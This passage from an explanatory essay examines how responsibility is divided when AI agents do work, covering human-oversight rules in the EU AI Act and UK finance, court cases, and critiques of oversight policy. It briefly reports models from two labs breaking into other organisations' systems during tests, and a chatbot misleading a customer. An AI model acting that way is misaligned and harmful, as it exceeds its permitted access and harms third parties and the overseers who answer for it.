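But whether a reviewer broke the ban doesn't reliably show who did the thinking. Suppose there are three reviewers. Anna, on the strict track, reads a paper for five hours, writes her review and has a model correct the grammar. Ben, on the same track, skims the paper for ten minutes and types three vague objections himself. Chloe, on the permissive track, asks a model for the paper's weaknesses and rewrites its answer in her own words. Anna and Chloe have broken a rule and Ben hasn't, but Anna is the only one of the three who can defend her review. A detector might catch Anna, but Ben's review contains no model-written text to detect. Chloe's violation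 would probably be hard to detect because her track allows some use of a model.

A disclosure form with only the question "Did you use AI?" would do no better. Anna and Chloe would both answer yes, and Ben would truthfully answer no. Ye wants disclosure to describe the role AI played because that would separate Anna from Chloe if both were honest, though it still wouldn't catch Ben.

### Asking people to defend a judgement

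Ye's main alternative is to pick out the judgements that matter most and require a person to own each one. At these "judgment ownership checkpoints", that person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting errors. For peer review, Ye suggests checkpoints for judging a paper's novelty, identifying its weaknesses and making the final recommendation. A newspaper might use them for the factual framing of a story and the risk of publishing it.

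A reviewer could use an objection that a model suggested, provided they had assessed it independently and could defend it. This deals with contribution dissolution because nobody has to establish where the objection came from. The finance supervisor would meet this standard if she could explain why $2,000 was a better limit than $5,000 and what would make her lower it.

Ye doesn't test the proposal, and it would be easy to implement badly. If a checkpoint is just a box marked "I understand this judgement and endorse it", people will tick it as readily as they sign invoices. Somebody has to ask them a question they couldn't have prepared for, which takes time. The invoice firm could choose ten approvals a month at random and question the manager who signed each one for ten minutes, which would take less than two hours a month. It should do this within a few days of the approval, while the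 manager can still remember the invoice.

A fluent answer isn't enough either, since the bank's loan consultants gave reasons they had invented. The person asking needs to compare the answers with the records. If a manager says the delivery was complete, somebody should check the delivery record. Checkpoints still need good logs of what information the agent had and what it did.

Some managers will be unable to explain their approvals, and it would be useful for the firm to know this before an accident. If half of them can't, a signature is little evidence that a manager understood what they approved.

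### Records that people try to avoid

The most serious objection to keeping detailed records is that they may be used for surveillance. A log that helps an auditor reconstruct one bad payment could also let a manager count how often each employee asked a chatbot for help. Ye accepts that detailed records can enable surveillance or crude judgements about effort. They could also lead to people losing credit for admitting to AI help, as the newsroom journalists feared.

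This would be bad for investigators as well as employees. Ye points out that people who expect to lose credit may switch to private tools or avoid the systems that keep logs. The firm would then have extensive logs of routine work but no record of the conversation investigators needed.

A firm can avoid some of this by recording agents in much more detail than people. It has good reason to log every document Heath Ledger opens and every change to its permissions. For the approving manager, it could record the decision, the evidence on the screen and a sentence of explanation for unusual payments, without storing drafts or keystrokes. The separation isn't perfect, because a log of a chatbot's inputs also records what an employee typed. The firm could allow access to those logs only for investigating a specific incident, keep them out of performance reviews and delete them after a fixed period.

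Ye also wants people to be able to disclose AI help without an immediate penalty. The firm would have to say in advance which uses are acceptable, so that an employee who had a model tidy up a memo could mention it as casually as using a spellchecker. It would also have to avoid penalizing the first embarrassing disclosure, or employees would stop disclosing.

The protection can't cover everything. If a manager admits to approving two hundred invoices without opening any of them, the firm has to respond, and the manager knows that. If the manager had no time to open them, the firm should treat the admission as a useful report. Otherwise it would be fair to hold the manager accountable, although the next manager in that position may then keep quiet.

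## Whom laws, standards and regulators hold responsible

As of December 2026, most of the rules that bear on AI at work hold the organisation responsible. A few, mostly in British finance and auditing, hold a named individual responsible, and judges discipline lawyers who file a chatbot's output without checking it. A firm can decide how to treat a manager who admits to signing invoices unread, but it has much less say over whether it owes somebody money or whether a regulator may question that manager directly.

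### An airline and its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could pay the normal fare for a flight and claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. He booked the flight, but another page of the website contradicted the chatbot, and the airline refused the refund. Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

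Air Canada argued that it couldn't be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. According to *A Word of Caution*, a summary by the law firm McMillan, the tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. In *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, the lawyer Kirsten Thompson (2024) reports that the tribunal found the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

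A low-level tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Hedley (2024), in a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, thought the decision analysed the problem rather superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The decision rests on negligence, so a company that had tested its chatbot carefully might have won. Under strict liability, which applies to keepers of dangerous animals such as lions, such care would not be a defence.

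Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that the law's methods of finding fault assume human agents, sequential decisions and causes that people can follow, and that none of these assumptions holds for AI agents. The Air Canada tribunal avoided this problem by asking what the airline owed its customer, so it didn't need to trace the chatbot's error to an engineer. This approach works less well when the victim never dealt with the company, as when an agent damages a stranger's systems. The ruling also left Air Canada to work out which of its employees should have corrected the chatbot.

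### What the EU requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on people who oversee AI systems. These rules apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. They divide the work between the provider that builds a system and the deployer that uses it.

Article 14, which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint in full, is mainly for providers. A provider must supply the system in a form that enables its overseers to:

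- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An auditor who began asking questions after six months, as in the laptop case, might find that the firm had lawfully deleted the logs.

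The EU AI Act's requirement that overseers have competence, authority and support is close to the view that a signature means little without the power to check. An overseer who can read a credit file but can't reverse the decision has competence without authority, and one with both but only six minutes per file arguably lacks support. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams tend to point to an organisation chart and assume it satisfies the requirement. A chart can show who has the job, but it is poor evidence of their competence.

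The Act doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system but doesn't require one to be present. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although other laws can waive this for police and border authorities.

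The German bank whose consultants had to present an AI tool's loan decisions could therefore comply without giving them any new power. It could assign oversight to three trained analysts at head office who can reverse a rejection. A customer would benefit only if somebody sent the case to the analysts.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act makes the provider responsible for making overseers aware of automation bias, although the bias arises at the deployer and depends partly on how the deployer organises the work. For example, a vendor can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop a bank from giving each analyst two hundred files a day.

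None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment the European Parliament and Council adopted in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons include delays to the technical standards that providers need to comply.

The postponement matters even more because the Act exempts some older systems. If a private bank puts a loan system into use in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, Articles 14 and 26 will never apply to it. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by August 2030.

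The same amendment weakened a duty that already applies to every deployer, whether or not its AI system is high-risk. Deployers must now take measures to help their staff develop a sufficient understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff have it.

People who suffer harm in the meantime have to rely mostly on ordinary law. In February 2025, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims involving AI easier to prove. A new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property and lost data, but it doesn't cover a company's financial losses.

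### Where an individual answers to a regulator

British financial regulation comes closest to the named-owner view. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which covers banks, insurers and most other authorised financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, a regulator can act against that manager personally, but must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

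The case of the bank TSB, which did not involve AI, gives some idea of what reasonable steps are. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank obtained enough assurance about whether its main supplier was ready. An executive who accepts an AI vendor's assurances just as readily could face a similar charge.

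The regime has no separate senior role for AI. At a larger bank, the chief operations role usually covers technology. The head of accounts payable might therefore manage the invoice agent day to day, while the operations chief answers to the regulator for it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain, by the end of the year, how much assurance it expects from senior managers about harm that AI causes.

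The reasonable steps test avoids the worst problem with naming an owner, because a senior manager is responsible for how the work is arranged, including whether one reviewer got sixty items a day, but not for every wrong payment.

When an audit firm reports on a British company's accounts, company law also requires one senior auditor to sign in their own name on the firm's behalf. Under the same law, signing creates no extra civil liability for that person, so the auditor answers for the audit while the firm would ordinarily pay for a bad one. A firm that uses an AI agent should divide responsibility between the agent's owner and itself in roughly the same way.

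The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, published guidance on AI in June 2025. The guidance uses a hypothetical tool to show how auditors might document its use. It adds no new requirements, and the partner in charge remains responsible for the quality of the audit. An accompanying review found that the six largest firms weren't formally monitoring how such tools affected audit quality, so a partner at one of them would have found it hard to tell whether the tools had made audits better or worse.

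### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts have been stricter with the people who use AI tools. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit in Alabama, lawyers defending the state's former prisons chief filed two motions that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three of them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

Only one of the three lawyers had used ChatGPT. Another had drafted the motions and hadn't checked the citations added later. The third headed their practice group and was named on the filings. The judge did not sanction their firm, Butler Snow, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such misconduct.

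The result is almost the reverse of the Air Canada case, where the company paid and no employee was held responsible. The difference makes sense because all three lawyers had the authority and capacity to catch the error. They owed duties to the court personally and could look up a citation in a minute or two. A manager with two hundred invoices and no delivery records is much less able to catch an error, so the lawyers' case is not a good model for every job that requires a signature.

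### Voluntary standards on roles

For most firms, the detailed advice on who should do what comes from documents that nobody has to follow.

NIST, the American standards agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) but doesn't check whether organisations follow it. The framework calls for organisations to document roles and lines of communication for managing AI risks, and for executives to take responsibility for decisions about those risks. It also calls for policies that distinguish the roles of people who work with AI systems from those of people who oversee them.

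ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for managing AI, is also voluntary, but a firm can pay an outside body to certify that it complies. The standard requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority for the relevant roles and tell people about them. It also covers how a firm divides responsibilities with its suppliers and customers, which the invoice firm had trouble with.

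Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI is more specific. It separates the duties of senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users, and suggests using contracts to define the duties of outside developers and vendors. It also recommends periodic checks on whether human oversight still works, which RACI tables and organisation charts don't provide.

Voluntary standards and guidance can gain legal force indirectly. A large customer can make ISO certification a condition of a contract. In Texas, a company can cite its adherence to NIST's guidance as part of its defence under the state's AI law. But certification mostly shows that a firm has a process for assigning roles.

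### Rules for the companies that build AI

The American state laws on AI laboratories hold the company responsible and concentrate on very serious harm.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
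| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Undergo independent audits every year from 2028 |

California also requires the published framework to cover the company's internal governance, so outsiders can at least read how a laboratory says it divides the work. Illinois's audits may be more useful, because an auditor can ask whether the people in the framework do what it describes.

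The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The accord is voluntary, although its supporters called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. It set no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since accepted. By 31 December, each should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

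Stan notes that the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, and missing the deadline would not break any law. An internal safety team is also a weaker commitment than a named owner, since the team may have no power to delay a release.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the July amendment didn't postpone, and fine developers up to 3% of their yearly sales. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The investigations could open in December or slip to January.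 As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, and in October lawyers doubted that it covered what happens during a company's internal tests, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, a developer's duties under the Act would be weakest during internal testing, when it knows least about what a model will do.

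### One payment to the wrong company

Suppose a firm's AI agent, which may pay small invoices without a signature, sends $1,900 to one supplier, Harlow Catering, instead of another, Harlow Cleaning. By the time anyone notices, the caterer has gone out of business.

| Rule | Force in December 2026 | Effect on the $1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract law | Binding | The firm still owes Harlow Cleaning the money |
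| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Postponed | None, because paying suppliers isn't a listed high-risk use |
| UK Senior Managers regime | Binding on financial firms | If the firm is a bank, a regulator could ask the responsible senior manager about its controls, though probably not over one payment |
| UK audit rules | Binding; the FRC's AI guidance adds no duties | The outside auditor answers for the audit of the accounts, in which $1,900 is probably too small to matter |
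| Court rules on citations | Binding on lawyers | None, unless the firm's lawyer cites invented cases while trying to recover the money |
| NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's framework | Voluntary | They would help the firm show who was supposed to be watching the agent |
| State laws and the White House accord | Some binding, some not | None, because they concern model developers and much graver harm |

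The firm can't escape liability to Harlow Cleaning by blaming the agent, for much the same reason that Air Canada couldn't blame its chatbot. As with the laptops, it probably couldn't recover the loss from the software vendor. The law therefore makes it fairly clear who pays, but the firm can choose who explains the payment and who changes the agent, or assign no one to do either.

If the firm were a bank and Heath Ledger had wrongly rejected a loan application, more laws would apply. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts significant decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. The AI Act's delayed oversight duties will apply to many systems that make such decisions from December 2027.

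### Can oversight rules protect bad systems?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. Giving a human a nominal role can satisfy the first kind of rule. People with real discretion often override good recommendations and accept bad ones, and explanations can make them trust a wrong answer more.

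Green then argues that such rules can do harm, because a government that couldn't otherwise justify an unreliable system can say that a person will catch its mistakes. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics raised concerns, it described the algorithm as only a second opinion. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined two officers, yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the people who bought and sold such a system more responsible than the officers who used it.

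Green instead proposes that an agency justify a system in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get approval from the public or an elected body. He thinks an algorithm should do most or all of the work when a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy. Matching small invoices to orders probably qualifies, but deciding whether to lend to somebody after a natural disaster doesn't.

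A well-written oversight rule can make it harder to shift blame onto the person overseeing the system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act presents oversight as protection against risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and data. Having a person watch an inaccurate system therefore doesn't make it lawful. Article 26 requires the deployer to ensure that overseers have competence, authority and support, so a bank that blames an exhausted, untrained analyst comes close to admitting that it broke the law. The officers in Detroit would have had a better defence under a rule like that.

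This reply depends on someone testing whether the oversight works. Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test it. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseers are trained and that there is a stop button. Or researchers can watch the overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correct errors, which costs much more and may need repeating when the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

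The bank could adapt the planted-invoice test by mixing 50 wrongful rejections and 50 sound ones into the analysts' normal files. If the analysts reverse 40 of the wrongful rejections and only two of the sound ones, the bank has good evidence that its oversight works. If they also reverse 30 of the sound ones, they are mostly reversing rejections whether or not they are sound. Green wants this sort of evidence before a system goes into use, so he and the defenders of the AI Act could agree on this point.

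They would still disagree about systems that are wrong to use however accurate they are. Green puts police facial recognition in this category, and human oversight cannot make such a system acceptable. The AI Act bans some such uses, but Green thought the original proposal banned too few. For uses that are not banned, his criticism will be hard to dismiss if the unfinished standards require only a training certificate and a stop button.
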